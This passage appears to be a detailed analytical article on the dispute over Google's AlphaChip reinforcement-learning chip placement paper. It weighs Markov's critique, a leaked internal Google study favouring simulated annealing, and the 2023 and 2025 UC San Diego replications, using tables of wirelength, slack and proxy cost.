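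Goldie and colleagues have since answered the demand for benchmarks by pointing to Ariane and to a 2021 follow-up paper that used circuits from a public 2015 contest. They add that fully open designs exist only for older process nodes, typically 28nm and above, where the physical problems differ from those below 7nm. They also write that anyone can test the code on any public circuit because it is open. Markov replies that the 2015 circuits have only a handful of macros each.

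The argument about process nodes is somewhat persuasive for timing and congestion, but much less so for wirelength, which can be compared on any circuit. RePlAce's developers had already published their own results on the 2004 circuits, so testing the learning system on the same circuits would also have let readers compare the two methods without wondering whether Google had set RePlAce up properly.

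### Objections that the paper alone can settle

*Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* lists sixteen doubts about the reporting, methods and baselines in Google's *Nature* paper. Readers can confirm several of them from the *Nature* paper alone.

The paper's most basic omission is the number, sizes and shapes of the macros in each TPU block, and how full the blocks are. Google kept these details confidential, which is reasonable for an unreleased chip, but without them readers can't tell whether the five blocks were hard to lay out or whether the results would extend to blocks with less free space. From the review file and advice that Google engineers gave the San Diego group, Markov infers that components filled about 60% of the area, and he notes that commercial chips are often denser.

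The six hours exclude pre-training. Markov adds that they cover only the placement of macros, whereas the times reported for RePlAce and commercial placers cover every component. Even in Google's preprint, RePlAce was faster, finishing in 1 to 3.5 hours against 3 to 6 for the learning system. "Fast" in the paper's title can therefore refer only to the comparison with human engineers. For that comparison, the paper reports a reduction from days or weeks to hours but gives no times for individual blocks. Markov asks whether the days or weeks include changes to the circuit itself or time when nobody was working on the layout.

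He also objects to the claim that the method improves area. The table supports his objection on four of the five blocks, where the differences in area are tiny, but not on block 2.

The paper reports no significance tests, and five blocks are too few for such tests to show much. If the learning system and the engineers were equally good, and each block were a coin toss, the system would win all five comparisons on worst slack one time in 32. That is suggestive, but less so because the table contains several other measures on which the system might have won all five. On both power and wirelength, it beat the engineers on three blocks out of five, and chance alone would produce a result at least that good half the time.

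### Objections that need other evidence

The coin-toss calculation assumes that nobody chose the five blocks because of their results, and the *Nature* paper doesn't show whether anyone did. Markov points out that Google had many more blocks to choose from, and in a later article he writes of cherry-picking. Goldie and colleagues deny this and say he offers no evidence. They also say their method won a blind comparison on 20 TPU blocks in May 2020.

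Others have since measured the noise in timing results from Google's code. Markov cites repeated runs by the San Diego group on a 45nm version of Ariane. Wirelength varied with a standard deviation of about half a percent. For worst slack the standard deviation was 28% of the average, and for total slack it was 57%. If the TPU layouts varied as much, the difference in worst slack between two equally good layouts would have a standard deviation of about 40% of their average. The gaps between the learning system and the engineers range from 11% on block 4 to 48% on block 3. No single block is therefore convincing, and the case for better timing rests on all five blocks favoring the learning system.

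This calculation is rough because the San Diego runs trained the network from scratch on a different circuit, while a pre-trained network may give steadier results, and because the engineers did not draw their layouts at random. But the only timing measure on which the learning system does best in every comparison is noisy, and the system was never trained to optimise it. Google could have addressed the doubt by repeating its runs with different random seeds and publishing the spread of results. Goldie and colleagues point instead to the layouts that Google has used in its chips.

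Markov's complaint that the human engineers are undescribed is partly unfair, because the preprint identifies them as a production team and mentions several weeks of revisions. But it does not give their number, their experience or the time they spent on each block. Engineers who have to deliver a working chip may also stop once a layout meets its requirements, even if another week would shorten the wires by 2%, whereas the learning system keeps optimising until its time runs out. It is therefore unclear how good the human baseline was. Markov notes that an IBM designer did better than Google's code in the San Diego tests, but those tests used different circuits.

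The hardest case is RePlAce, which Google ran on clustered netlists. Markov argues that clustering takes away RePlAce's main strength, moving huge numbers of small components at once, and creates large clumps that are hard to pack without overlap. But Google found that clusters helped RePlAce, and Goldie and colleagues say they corresponded extensively with Kahng before publication to make sure they were using appropriate settings. This answers the charge of carelessness well and makes it less likely that Google deliberately weakened the baseline.

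Google left RePlAce's timing-driven mode off, then used timing to disqualify its layout of block 3 and, in part, that of block 1. Leaving the mode off was arguably even-handed, because the learning system had no information about timing either. But if the aim was to find out whether the new method beat the best that existing tools could do, Google should have turned it on. RePlAce also has a congestion-driven mode, and congestion was the other reason Google ruled out its layouts.

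New experiments are needed to show how much these settings mattered, and the early ones did not fully vindicate RePlAce. Markov reports that RePlAce clearly beat Google's method on the 2004 circuits, where layouts are compared only by wirelength. He concedes that it still lost to Google's code on the newer designs that the San Diego group ran through commercial tools, because its layouts were harder to route, but the gap was much smaller than in the *Nature* paper.

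## The internal Google study that favoured simulated annealing

Readers of the *Nature* paper could not tell how good Google's annealer was. A second group of researchers at Google, who had access to the code, improved the annealer and compared it with the learning system again. They also ran tests on the public circuits that Kahng had asked for as a reviewer. They concluded that annealing does better, and reported this in a manuscript titled *Stronger Baselines for Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning in Chip Placement*. In February 2022 Google declined to publish the manuscript, and a copy became public on 28 March.

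### Who wrote it and why

The authors were Bae, Yazdanbakhsh, Kim, Chatterjee, Woo and Markov, some of whom worked outside Google. According to Slashdot's *Another Firing Among Google's AI Brain Trust, and More Discord*, which excerpts a New York Times report, Chatterjee led the team. Google dismissed him in March 2022, and he sued. According to Markov, reporters found that Google had asked some of its researchers to check the claims about the method, and that these researchers disputed them well before the AlphaChip team submitted its paper to *Nature*. Google then reportedly allowed Chatterjee and others to write a paper about their doubts.

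The authors knew the field well, but not all of them were neutral. Markov had worked on rival placement methods for two decades, and he and his student Saurabh Adya had released the public circuits used in the test. Markov later cited the study as independent evidence without disclosing that he had co-written it. Bae, by contrast, had co-written Google's 2020 preprint. The team also had access to the TPU blocks, Google's internal code and the original annealer, which no later critic has had.

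### The test

The team used 20 TPU blocks, four times as many as in the main table of the *Nature* paper, and 17 public circuits from 2004, called the IBM circuits. Each public circuit has 178 to 786 macros and 12,000 to 210,000 standard cells, according to Cheng and colleagues, who later ran their own tests on the set. The circuits have macros of several sizes and little free space, conditions in which Google's coarse grid should do the most harm.

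The study compared the learning system with simulated annealing and RePlAce. The learning system ran on Google's internal code, with the same computing resources and six-hour protocol as in the *Nature* paper, and Markov says these runs trained until they converged. Annealing got the same amount of computation. RePlAce received the full netlist instead of the clusters Google had given it. It ran in its fast mode, not its high-quality mode, so these results are probably not its best. The team did not test commercial software or human engineers.

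The study scored layouts by proxy cost and half-perimeter wirelength, and reported no power, area or timing figures. In slides for their 2023 study, Cheng and colleagues call proxy cost and wirelength weak measures. But Google's earlier comparison with annealing also used only proxy measures, so the internal study could test that comparison fairly, even though it could not show which method makes better chips.

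### What changed in the annealer

Google's annealer could swap two macros, shift a macro or mirror it. The new version added a "move" action, which sends a macro to a different part of the block, and a "shuffle" action, which rearranges several macros at once.

Without "move", a macro can get stuck. Suppose a macro on the left of a block belongs on the right, with five bad positions in between. Shifts have to carry it through all five. If each step raises the cost by an amount equal to the current temperature, the annealer accepts each with a probability of 37%, and all five in a row with a probability of less than 1%, even if it proposes the right shifts in the right order. A single "move" skips the positions in between, and the annealer always accepts it if the new position lowers the cost. A swap can do the same only if the macro on the other side has a suitable size, which is less likely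 when macros vary a lot in size.

The team also changed the starting layouts. Google's annealer began with a greedy packing, which fills the block with macros from the lower-left corner to the upper-right. The new study added a spiral, which places macros in sequence around the edge, much as engineers used to do by hand. A good starting layout helps an annealer with a fixed time limit because less time goes to correcting poor placements.

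The annealer's results also depend on its settings. If the temperature is too high, the annealer moves at random, and if the temperature is too low, it settles on the first decent layout it finds. Another setting controls how often the force-directed routine repositions the clusters of standard cells. Repositioning them after every action would give accurate scores but take far too long. In the annealer that Cheng and colleagues wrote from the manuscript's description, the routine runs once every 2n to 5n actions, where n is the number of macros. For Ariane, which has 133 macros, that is once every 266 to 665 actions. Between runs, the annealer scores macro positions against clusters that haven't yet adjusted to them.

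Such changes can easily reverse a result. In the preprint's test, the annealer's total cost was 8% to 27% higher than the learning system's. When the San Diego group later improved its own annealer, the proxy cost fell by up to 26% in the same running time, so two annealers can differ as much as annealing and learning did in Google's test. The equal computing budget probably mattered less, because Google already aimed for roughly equal processor time in the preprint.

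The same reasoning applies to the learning system, which also has many settings. Two methods given equal computation may not be tuned with equal care, and each team had a reason to tune the method it expected to win.

### What the study found

In *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, Markov writes that when both systems minimised the same cost function, the improved annealer typically produced better results than the learning system in less time. The improvement came from changes to the annealer within Google's existing code, so a different cost function or a different way of placing the clusters cannot explain it.

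Markov does not say how often annealing won on the TPU blocks or by how much, and his list of the circuits on which it won in this study includes only public ones. His word "typically" also suggests that there were exceptions. He is more definite about pre-training, which the team tested with Google's internal code. He reports that its effect was small at best and did not change how the learning system compared with annealing or RePlAce. This finding would be important if it holds, because the lack of pre-training is one of Google's main objections to the 2023 San Diego study. But Markov gives no figures for it either.

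He puts the learning system's wirelength disadvantage on the public circuits at about 20%. The 60% gap to RePlAce on IBM10 (44.1 against 27.5) is far larger than usual.

The learning system may have done worse in the test because the team followed the *Nature* paper's description and so left out the rough initial placement that Google used to even out the clusters. When Cheng and colleagues tested this step on Ariane, the proper initial placement made the finished wires 7% to 10% shorter than useless ones did. Goldie and colleagues object that the useless placements produced degenerate clusters, and they report no loss on a TPU block when they skipped the step and balanced the clusters in another way. Even a 10% reduction would lower the learning system's figure for IBM10 only to 39.7, still 44% above RePlAce's.

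### The same circuits in San Diego

In their 2023 study, Cheng and colleagues placed the macros of the 17 public circuits using either the learning system, run from Google's released code, or their own annealer. They then fixed the macros and placed the standard cells with the same two academic programs, RePlAce and NTUplace3, so differences in wirelength between learning and annealing come from the macro positions.

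Annealing produced shorter wires than the learning system on 16 of the 17 circuits, and RePlAce produced shorter wires than annealing on 15. RePlAce had the lowest proxy cost on every circuit, and the learning system had the highest. On average, the learning system's wires were 16% longer than annealing's and 35% longer than RePlAce's. Patrick Madden, a computer scientist at Binghamton University and a critic of the *Nature* paper, told Communications of the ACM that RePlAce's advantage of "30 to 35%" was consistent with the leaked manuscript.

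The gaps vary a great deal. These are three of the circuits, with wirelengths in millions of units:

| Circuit | Learning system | Annealing | RePlAce |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM10 | 54.7 | 37.1 | 39.5 |
| IBM12 | 48.2 | 40.3 | 30.5 |
| IBM18 | 43.1 | 43.8 | 39.7 |

The San Diego figures for IBM10 do not match Markov's. The learning system's wirelength is 24% higher than in the internal study, and RePlAce's is 44% higher. Cheng and colleagues say their RePlAce results are similar to the manuscript's overall, so IBM10 seems to be an exception. It is also one of only two circuits on which annealing beat RePlAce in the San Diego study, which suggests RePlAce's run went badly on that circuit. The learning system loses on IBM10 in both studies, but the exact margin deserves little weight.

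San Diego's learning results were worse than the manuscript's on 15 of the 17 circuits, while its annealing results were better on 10. San Diego's gap between the two methods is therefore probably larger than the one the internal team found. The discrepancy does not look large enough to put the learning system ahead, at least on IBM10, where the internal study's learning result of 44.1, though better than San Diego's, is still 19% above San Diego's annealing result of 37.1.

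### Google's case against the study

Google had a committee review the manuscript before deciding whether to publish it. Goldie and colleagues call the committee independent and quote its verdict from Jon Orwant's sworn declaration of June 2022 for the lawsuit. The committee found that the manuscript's claims and conclusions were "not scientifically backed by the experiments". It added that others had independently reproduced the learning system's results on the original datasets, which cast doubt on the manuscript's much weaker results for it.

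This second point is relevant but limited. If another team at Google got good results from the same method, *Stronger Baselines* may have run it badly. But the manuscript's main complaint is that the *Nature* paper's annealer was weak, and reproducing the learning results doesn't address that. The learning system could work as well as Google says and still lose to a good annealer.

Goldie and colleagues say they gave the committee one-line scripts that produced significantly better reinforcement learning results than the manuscript's and outperformed its improved annealer. They say they still don't know where the manuscript's numbers came from. If they are right, the study compared its preferred method with a poorly configured rival, which is what its authors had accused Google of doing.

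The claim is hard to assess because Goldie and colleagues give no scores and do not say whether the scripts ran on the TPU blocks, the public circuits or both. If they ran on the public circuits, the San Diego results are some evidence against the claim. Google's released code did even worse in San Diego's tests than the manuscript had reported, so the internal team's learning runs were not unusually poor. But San Diego used fewer machines and no pre-training, either of which could have made its runs worse. The claim also covers only annealing, not RePlAce, which had the shortest wires on most of the public circuits.

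Markov's two articles appeared before Goldie and colleagues described the scripts, and neither article mentions them. He answers the general charge by saying that the team used Google's own code, gave it the same resources as in the *Nature* paper, and tried it with pre-training. He also argues that the agreement between the internal study and San Diego's makes both more credible. That is true for the public circuits, but the San Diego researchers had no access to the TPU blocks, so their results cannot corroborate the internal team's findings on those blocks.

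### What outsiders can check

Anyone can download the IBM circuits and test a placer on them. *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning for Chip Macro Placement*, by three Stanford students, Hagenlocker, Herrmann and Schreyögg, describes a small learned placer that starts from RePlAce's layouts and improves them. It beat annealing on proxy cost on all 17 circuits and RePlAce on 16. Learning could therefore still be useful on these circuits, although starting from RePlAce's layouts gives this placer a great advantage over Google's.

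Researchers cannot check other parts of the manuscript, even on public circuits. Its code was not released, and Cheng and colleagues say they cannot reproduce its learning results or its proxy costs for annealing. The proxy costs depend on the weights for density and congestion and on assumptions about how much room there is for wires, none of which they know. The circuits also cannot show which method gives better timing or power, because the versions that commercial tools would need are malformed, so researchers cannot route these layouts with those tools.

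The TPU blocks matter more for Google's claims, because the method was built for blocks like them. By Markov's own estimate, they are also less crowded than the IBM circuits, so a coarse grid should do less harm. Only Google can repeat the TPU part of the study. It could publish the committee's report, the scripts and the scores for each of the 20 blocks without releasing the designs, as it did with the scores for five blocks in *Nature*.

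## The UC San Diego replication of 2023

Researchers outside Google could not run its method until January 2022, when the company released the code as Circuit Training. *An Open-Source Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Chip Placement* (Mirhoseini and Goldie, 2022) presented this code as an open-source version of the method published in *Nature*. A group at UC San Diego led by Cheng and Kahng spent about a year working out what the code did, running it on other circuits and comparing it with five other ways of placing macros. They concluded in their 2023 study that human experts and simulated annealing usually did better.

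### What Google released

The release contained the neural networks and the training program. The function that computes the proxy cost and the force-directed routine that places the clusters came only as a binary, a compiled program that people can run but not read. In June 2022 Google added the scripts that group standard cells into clusters, but according to TILOS, the research institute that hosts the San Diego project, these also relied on the binary. Communications of the ACM (2023) reported that the release also lacked both the simulated annealer that Google had used as a baseline and a translator from ordinary chip-design files to the format that the code reads. The TPU blocks were missing too, including the 20 on which Google had pre-trained the network.

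Goldie and colleagues nevertheless describe the method as "fully open-source". They write that every line of the learning method is available, that the two functions are supplied as binaries only for speed, and that source code or binaries cover all the steps before and after. They also say that a separate team at Google replicated the *Nature* results before releasing the code. Their description is fair for the learning algorithm, but outsiders could not read the formula the network was trained to minimise or rerun any comparison in the paper's main table.

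The code also differs from the paper. Both give the network a table of connections between components, but the paper builds it from register distance, while the code counts only direct connections. If one memory feeds a cluster of logic that feeds a second memory, the paper's table links the two memories, while the code's table links each of them only to the cluster. The code's table therefore gives the network less direct information about which macros share a signal path, which matters for timing. The code's default weights, 0.5 for congestion and 1.0 for density, are also far higher than the paper's. Cheng and colleagues used 0.5 for both.

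To fill the gaps, the group wrote its own annealer and translator and worked out the two hidden functions from the binary's behaviour, with help from Google engineers. Goldie and colleagues call this reverse-engineering unnecessary and warn that it may have introduced errors. Large errors in the cost function are unlikely. TILOS's *Our Progress*, the project's public log, shows that the rebuilt function and Google's binary agree to at least seven digits on wirelength and congestion for Google's version of Ariane. The learning runs also used Google's released code, and the rebuilt functions mainly served the annealer.

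### How the study worked

The main experiment used three open-source circuits at two process nodes, 45nm and 12nm, which makes six tests:

- **Ariane** has 133 macros, all the same size.
- **BlackParrot**, a processor with four cores, has 220 macros of six sizes and, at 45nm, about 770,000 components.
- **MemPool Group**, a cluster of small processors with shared memory, has 324 macros of four sizes and about 2.7 million components.

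The group had to modify Ariane's public source code to match Google's version, because the code produces 136 memories and Google's version has 133. The group's first version also filled only 51% of the block, while Google's filled 68%, so the group made a second version to match.

Besides the learning system, the study tested annealing, RePlAce, Cadence's CMP, human experts and AutoDMP, an Nvidia program that places macros and standard cells together and tunes its own settings. The human layouts came from IBM, ETH Zurich and UC San Diego. TILOS credits one manual layout of Ariane to Zhiang Wang, a co-author of the study.

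Each method supplied only the macro positions. The group then loaded these into Cadence's Innovus software, which moved the macros to legal positions, laid the power wiring, placed the standard cells, built the clock tree, routed the wires and made final improvements. The results are therefore for finished blocks, unlike the figures in Google's main table. Cadence and Synopsys, another design-software company, had recently changed their policies to let researchers publish the scripts that control their tools.

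### Results on finished blocks

On the two larger circuits, human experts beat the learning system at both nodes. The 45nm results are as follows, with slack closer to zero being better:

| Circuit | Method | Routed wirelength (m) | Power (mW) | Worst slack (ps) | Total slack (ns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane | Learning system | 4.88 | 834 | −102 | −68.3 |
| Ariane | Human | 4.68 | 832 | −88 | −46.8 |
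| Ariane | CMP | 4.06 | 852 | −154 | −196.5 |
| BlackParrot | Learning system | 36.8 | 4,627 | −185 | −1,040.8 |
| BlackParrot | Human | 25.9 | 4,470 | −97 | −321.9 |
| BlackParrot | CMP | 23.1 | 4,429 | −144 | −356.2 |
| MemPool | Learning system | 123.3 | 2,761 | −69 | −119.3 |
| MemPool | Human | 107.6 | 2,640 | −49 | −11.9 |
| MemPool | CMP | 102.9 | 2,587 | −20 | −1.0 |

The learning system's figures for Ariane are averages over six runs in TILOS's log. The human result for Ariane and the CMP results for the two larger circuits come from the group's 2025 paper. Where the group scored the same human or CMP layout both in that paper and earlier, the scores are identical.

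The learning system's wires on BlackParrot were 42% longer than the human expert's and 59% longer than CMP's. On MemPool they were 15% and 20% longer. The group published only relative figures for 12nm, to protect the factory's confidential data. In slides by Cheng and colleagues, the human experts' wires were 36% shorter than the learning system's on BlackParrot and 11% shorter on MemPool, with power 7% to 8% lower.

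The results for Ariane are less clear-cut. CMP had much shorter wires than the learning system, but its timing was worse and it used more power. The human layout was slightly better than the learning system's average on all four measures, by margins that a different run could erase. This pattern fits the objection that a coarse grid suits macros of one size and handles mixed sizes badly. It doesn't prove the objection, because BlackParrot and MemPool are also much larger than Ariane.

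The group also tested how much macro placement matters for Ariane. Because Ariane's macros are all the same size, the group could shuffle them randomly among the positions the learning system had chosen. In four shuffles, wire length grew by 21% to 22%, but power rose by only about 1%. Small differences in power on Ariane are therefore weak evidence of how well a method places macros.

Annealing had a lower proxy cost than the learning system in four of the six tests, whereas it had the lower cost on all 17 of the 2004 circuits. RePlAce gave no result in two of the six tests, and Goldie and colleagues point out that even what they consider a weakened version of their method outperformed RePlAce.

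The learning system was also slow. Training took 32 hours for Ariane, 51 for BlackParrot and 81 for MemPool, while annealing stopped after 12.5 hours and CMP needed 3 minutes, 20 minutes and 2 hours. But annealing ran on 320 processor threads, using 4,000 thread-hours per circuit. If one GPU counts as ten processors, as in the *Nature* paper, and each collector counts as one, the learning system used about 3,400 processor-hours for Ariane, 5,400 for BlackParrot and 8,600 for MemPool. The 2023 annealer therefore finished sooner mostly because more of its work ran in parallel. On Ariane, it used slightly more computation than the learning system. CMP used far less than either, at under 3 processor-hours for BlackParrot.

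Goldie and colleagues say the comparison with CMP is inappropriate because the version tested was closed-source software released after their method and might have built on it. That objection doesn't apply to the comparisons with human layouts or the annealer. Their main complaints are that the group skipped pre-training, used too little computing power, stopped training too early and chose outdated process nodes. The group tried to address all four in its 2025 study.

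### A lower proxy cost and a better block

The study also gives evidence on whether lowering the proxy cost improves the finished chip. Google's code includes an optional clean-up step, coordinate descent, which moves macros one at a time to reduce the cost. When the group ran it on six layouts of Ariane, the average proxy cost fell by 13%, from 0.842 to 0.735, but the routed wires became only 0.7% shorter.

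In a second test, the group compared the proxy costs of 15 Ariane layouts, which ranged from 0.83 to 0.90, with the final measurements. One layout with a proxy cost of 0.868 had a total slack of −14 nanoseconds. Another had a better proxy cost, 0.834, but a worse total slack of −94 nanoseconds. Cheng and colleagues concluded that the proxy cost correlates poorly with final quality.

Goldie and colleagues reply that the correlation was positive, though weak, for every final measure except standard-cell area. They also object that the group gave no reason for excluding layouts with proxy costs above 0.9. Leaving out bad layouts tends to weaken a correlation, so the proxy cost may be better at separating poor layouts from decent ones than this test suggests. But a placer also has to choose among its best candidates, and the proxy cost was little help with that on Ariane.

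### Whether the system had a head start

When Google released the grouping scripts in June 2022, the San Diego group found that the code took as input a netlist in which every component already had a position. The *Nature* paper had not mentioned this. The positions came from physical synthesis, an earlier step in which commercial software chooses the logic gates and roughly places them. *Google's claims of super-human AI chip layout back under the microscope*, in The Register, explained that critics suspected this software had given the learning system a head start. In the San Diego tests, the learning system and the annealer worked with clusters based on such positions, while RePlAce, AutoDMP and the human experts received no positions.

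The positions affect the network only through the clusters of standard cells. After hMETIS forms the clusters, the grouping program breaks up any cluster wider or taller than about a quarter of the block's side, and merges very small clusters into their neighbours. It needs the cells' positions to measure a cluster's size.

The group tested the effect on the 45nm version of Ariane by replacing all the positions with a single point. It tried three different points, then left positions out altogether:

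| Positions used for clustering | Routed wirelength (m) | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| From physical synthesis | 4.296 | – |
| All near the middle | 4.739 | +10.3% |
| All in the lower-left corner | 4.607 | +7.2% |
| All in the upper-right corner | 4.646 | +8.2% |
| None | 4.304 | +0.2% |

Cheng and colleagues reported the three single-point tests in the 2023 study and concluded that initial placement can significantly improve the method's results. They left out the last test, which appears only in TILOS's log. In that test, hMETIS made the same number of clusters from the connections alone, and the program skipped the break-up and merge steps. The log includes the comment that leaving out coordinates "does not affect results by much".

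Goldie and Mirhoseini, who had both left Google in mid-2022, first replied in March 2023 that the issue was "of no practical concern" because engineers must run physical synthesis before any placement method. In 2024 Goldie and colleagues called the single-point test contrived because it produced degenerate clusters. They then ran their own test on a block of the sixth-generation TPU, skipping the rebalancing step and setting hMETIS to keep the clusters as even as possible. Without initial placement, wirelength was less than 1% lower (5,133 against 5,176), but timing was slightly worse, with worst slack changing from −0.046 to −0.048 and total slack from −2.466 to −2.583. They say they have since dropped the rebalancing step from production.

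This is one test on one confidential block, but it agrees with the San Diego group's own unpublished result. The original effect may also have been smaller than 10%. All three comparisons rely on the same baseline run. When Google engineers trained on the same clustered netlist, the routed wires came to 4.378 metres, which would reduce the gaps to between 5% and 8%. In the six repeated runs on Ariane, at a faster clock, wirelength ranged from 4.65 to 5.06 metres, with a standard deviation of 2.8%. (Markov cites only about half a percent for the group's repeated runs.) In another run, the group used genuine positions from the synthesis tool for both macros and standard cells, and the wires measured 4.591 metres, almost as long as with all the components in the lower-left corner.

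The group repeated the experiment for its 2025 paper with newer code, longer training and a 7nm version of Ariane. This time the run with genuine positions had the greatest total wire length, at 1.026 metres. The runs with useless positions had between 0.952 and 0.993 metres of wire, and the run with no positions had 0.975 metres. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that this differs from their earlier finding.

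The evidence now favours Google on the main point. Good positions seem to give the learning system little or no advantage over having none, although bad ones can spoil the clusters. The complaint about the *Nature* paper still stands, because its description of the method omitted a step that the released code required.

### Whether Google engineers validated the work

In October 2022 the San Diego group sent Google engineers its netlist of the 45nm Ariane and the clustered version. The engineers trained the system on the clustered netlist and got a proxy cost of 0.7997, compared with San Diego's 0.7900. The training curves and final measurements were also similar. In their conference slides, Cheng and colleagues took this as confirmation that they had set up the code correctly.

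Goldie and colleagues deny that Google engineers confirmed the study's technical correctness. They say the engineers confirmed only that they could train from scratch on one simple test case from the code's quick-start guide. They say the same engineers warned the San Diego group about its limited computing power and its use of cost weights that had not been adjusted for older process nodes. They also object that the study's acknowledgements list the *Nature* paper's corresponding authors, who learned of the study only after it came out.

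The test case in the log is San Diego's own netlist, not one from Google's guide, which contradicts part of this account. But Goldie and colleagues are right that the check was narrow. It shows that the group could run the code on Ariane about as well as Google could, without pre-training. It doesn't show whether the same was true on BlackParrot and MemPool, where the learning system did worst. The group tried several combinations of weights on two of the 2004 circuits, and annealing won with all of them. That test measured only proxy cost and estimated wirelength, so it doesn't show how other weights would have affected the finished 45nm blocks.

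### Whether others could repeat the tests

Cheng and colleagues at San Diego presented their work as an open alternative to Google's tests on confidential TPU blocks, and say anyone can download the benchmarks. Goldie and colleagues reply that they could not reproduce any result in the study's main table. The 12nm circuits depend on proprietary factory data, and the published scores are only relative. For the 45nm circuits, Goldie's team says it asked for the synthesised netlists more than ten times, starting in February 2024, but did not receive them. The team adds that the paper on AutoDMP reports different results for the same 45nm circuits.

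The group had shared its Ariane netlist with Google engineers in 2022, so the complaint is strongest for BlackParrot and MemPool. The circuit descriptions and scripts are public, so a researcher with a Cadence licence can synthesise a netlist again. That should be enough to check whether human experts or CMP beat the learning system by a wide margin. But it would not let the researcher repeat the learning runs exactly, because the hMETIS program in Google's code can produce different clusters each time. Cheng and colleagues conceded in 2025 that they could no longer regenerate the clustered netlists from their 2023 study.

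## The UC San Diego repeat with Google's pre-trained model

Cheng and colleagues repeated their tests in the 2025 study to answer Google's objections one by one. Google's authors had also criticized the 2023 study because it was an invited conference paper without peer review. A journal accepted the new study in December 2025.

The group kept its three circuits, Ariane, BlackParrot and MemPool, and added a 7nm version of each to the 45nm and 12nm versions, for nine tests. It used the same steps as before to get from macro positions to finished wiring. Using Google's code as of February 2025, the group both trained the learning system from scratch and fine-tuned the pre-trained model that Google released in 2024.

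Cheng and colleagues conclude that human experts and simulated annealing are still better than Google's method. Their data support this for human experts on the two larger circuits, and for annealing on wirelength but not on timing.

### Reimplemented code and a stronger annealer

Goldie and colleagues' warning about errors in the rebuilt code matters little for the 2025 study. Only the annealer used that code, for speed, and Google's own program computed the final proxy costs. An error would have made the annealer optimize for the wrong goal, which would most likely have made Google's method look better by comparison.

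The 2023 annealer ran 320 separate searches and kept the best result. The new one runs 80 searches that share their progress, a technique from 1994 called "go with the winners":

1. The program starts 80 searches, half from the spiral layout and half from the greedy packing.
2. Each search makes random changes. It swaps, shifts, moves or shuffles macros with a probability of 24% each, and flips one with a probability of 4%. The temperature starts at 0.005 and falls steadily to almost zero.
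3. After a tenth of the run, the program ranks the 80 layouts by proxy cost. It keeps the best eight and overwrites the other 72 with copies of them, so that there are ten of each.
4. The searches continue separately from these layouts. The program repeats the ranking and copying after each further tenth, nine times in total.
5. At the end, Google's program scores the best layout from each search, and the one with the lowest cost wins.

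Separate searches spend much of their time refining layouts that have no chance of being the best. Copying shifts that effort to the promising layouts, and keeping eight layouts instead of one preserves some variety. On Ariane, each search tries about 48 million changes.

The new annealer needs a quarter as many processor threads as the old one. It produced shorter wires and lower power in all three 45nm tests, but better total slack in only one. The 2023 annealer had already beaten the pre-trained model's proxy cost in two of those tests, so the improvement did not decide that comparison.

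### No pre-training

Google's main complaint about the 2023 study was that it did not pre-train the model. Goldie and colleagues compared this to judging AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, by a version that had never seen a game. Cheng and colleagues reply that Google's code came without pre-training scripts at the time. They also quote a January 2022 note in Google's repository, which describes results from training from scratch on Ariane as "comparable or better" than the *Nature* paper's fine-tuned results.

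The 2025 study used a model that Google had pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks. The table shows routed wirelength in metres, followed by total negative slack in nanoseconds. Slack values closer to zero are better.

| Test | Pre-trained model | Annealing | Human | CMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane, 45nm | 5.00 / −52 | 3.98 / −117 | 4.68 / −47 | 4.06 / −197 |
| BlackParrot, 45nm | 33.2 / −1,487 | 28.9 / −3,013 | 25.9 / −322 | 23.1 / −356 |
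| MemPool, 45nm | 112.5 / −32 | 115.2 / −6 | 107.6 / −12 | 102.9 / −1 |
| Ariane, 7nm | 1.01 / −105 | 0.89 / −141 | 1.18 / −82 | 0.84 / −146 |
| BlackParrot, 7nm | 8.9 / −1,449 | 7.3 / −425 | 6.5 / −357 | 6.1 / −240 |
| MemPool, 7nm | 27.2 / −629 | 26.9 / −941 | 24.6 / −193 | 23.3 / −225 |

The human experts did best against the model on the two larger circuits, BlackParrot and MemPool, each tested at three nodes. In five of those six tests, the human layout was better on wirelength, power, area and both slack measures. In the sixth, MemPool at 45nm, the human layout was worse only on area, by 0.05%. CMP, Cadence's commercial placer, had the shortest wires in eight of the nine tests overall, all except Ariane at 45nm, where annealing's wires were 2% shorter.

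Annealing had the lowest proxy cost in six of the nine tests, and Google's code had the lowest in the three MemPool tests. (Cheng and colleagues say the pre-trained model won two of those and training from scratch won one, but in their table the pre-trained model appears to have won all three.) Annealing also had shorter wires than the pre-trained model in seven tests. The model did better on timing. Its total negative slack, the sum of its timing shortfalls, was smaller than annealing's in six tests by the paper's count, or five by the scores in its table. On BlackParrot at 45nm, annealing's total was twice the model's.

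The repeat also measured how pre-training affects a finished block, which the *Nature* paper had not done. Compared with training from scratch, pre-training shortened BlackParrot's wires by 31% at 45nm, 16% at 12nm and 22% at 7nm. On MemPool it shortened them by 6% at 45nm and 10% at 12nm, and at 7nm only the pre-trained version trained successfully. On Ariane it made little difference at 12nm and 7nm, and at 45nm it made the wires 7% longer. Most of these figures come from single runs, but pre-training helped consistently on the large circuits. Google was right that leaving it out put its method at a disadvantage there. But on BlackParrot at 45nm, the pre-trained model's wires were still 28% longer than the human expert's.

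Google could answer that its model was pre-trained on the wrong kind of block for this test. According to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, the company pre-trains on blocks from earlier TPUs, such as memory controllers and data transport buffers, before placing the blocks of a new one. BlackParrot and MemPool, by contrast, are clusters of processors. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip* reports that Google recommends pre-training on one's own blocks for best results.

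The San Diego group pre-trained its own model for Ariane, following a 2022 paper in which Yue, Songhori and other Google researchers pre-trained on seven slices of a block and fine-tuned on the eighth. The group made seven variants of Ariane by mirroring the positions of the outer pins or shifting them along the edge by 3% of a side. The resulting model had a higher proxy cost than Google's at all three nodes. At 7nm it reached 0.967, against 0.950 for Google's model and 0.965 for a model trained from scratch. All three took about equally long to converge, whereas Yue and colleagues had found that training from scratch took five times longer.

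But seven near-copies of one circuit are a poor substitute for 20 different blocks. The group also had trouble pre-training on larger sets of variants. On MemPool at 45nm, pre-training worked with three or four variants and failed with five or seven. At 12nm it failed with every set. These runs lasted only 50 iterations, and Cheng and colleagues leave open whether more computation would have made them succeed. The *Nature* paper reported better results with more training blocks, so outsiders still cannot reproduce the part of the method that Google considers its key advantage.

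### Too little computing power

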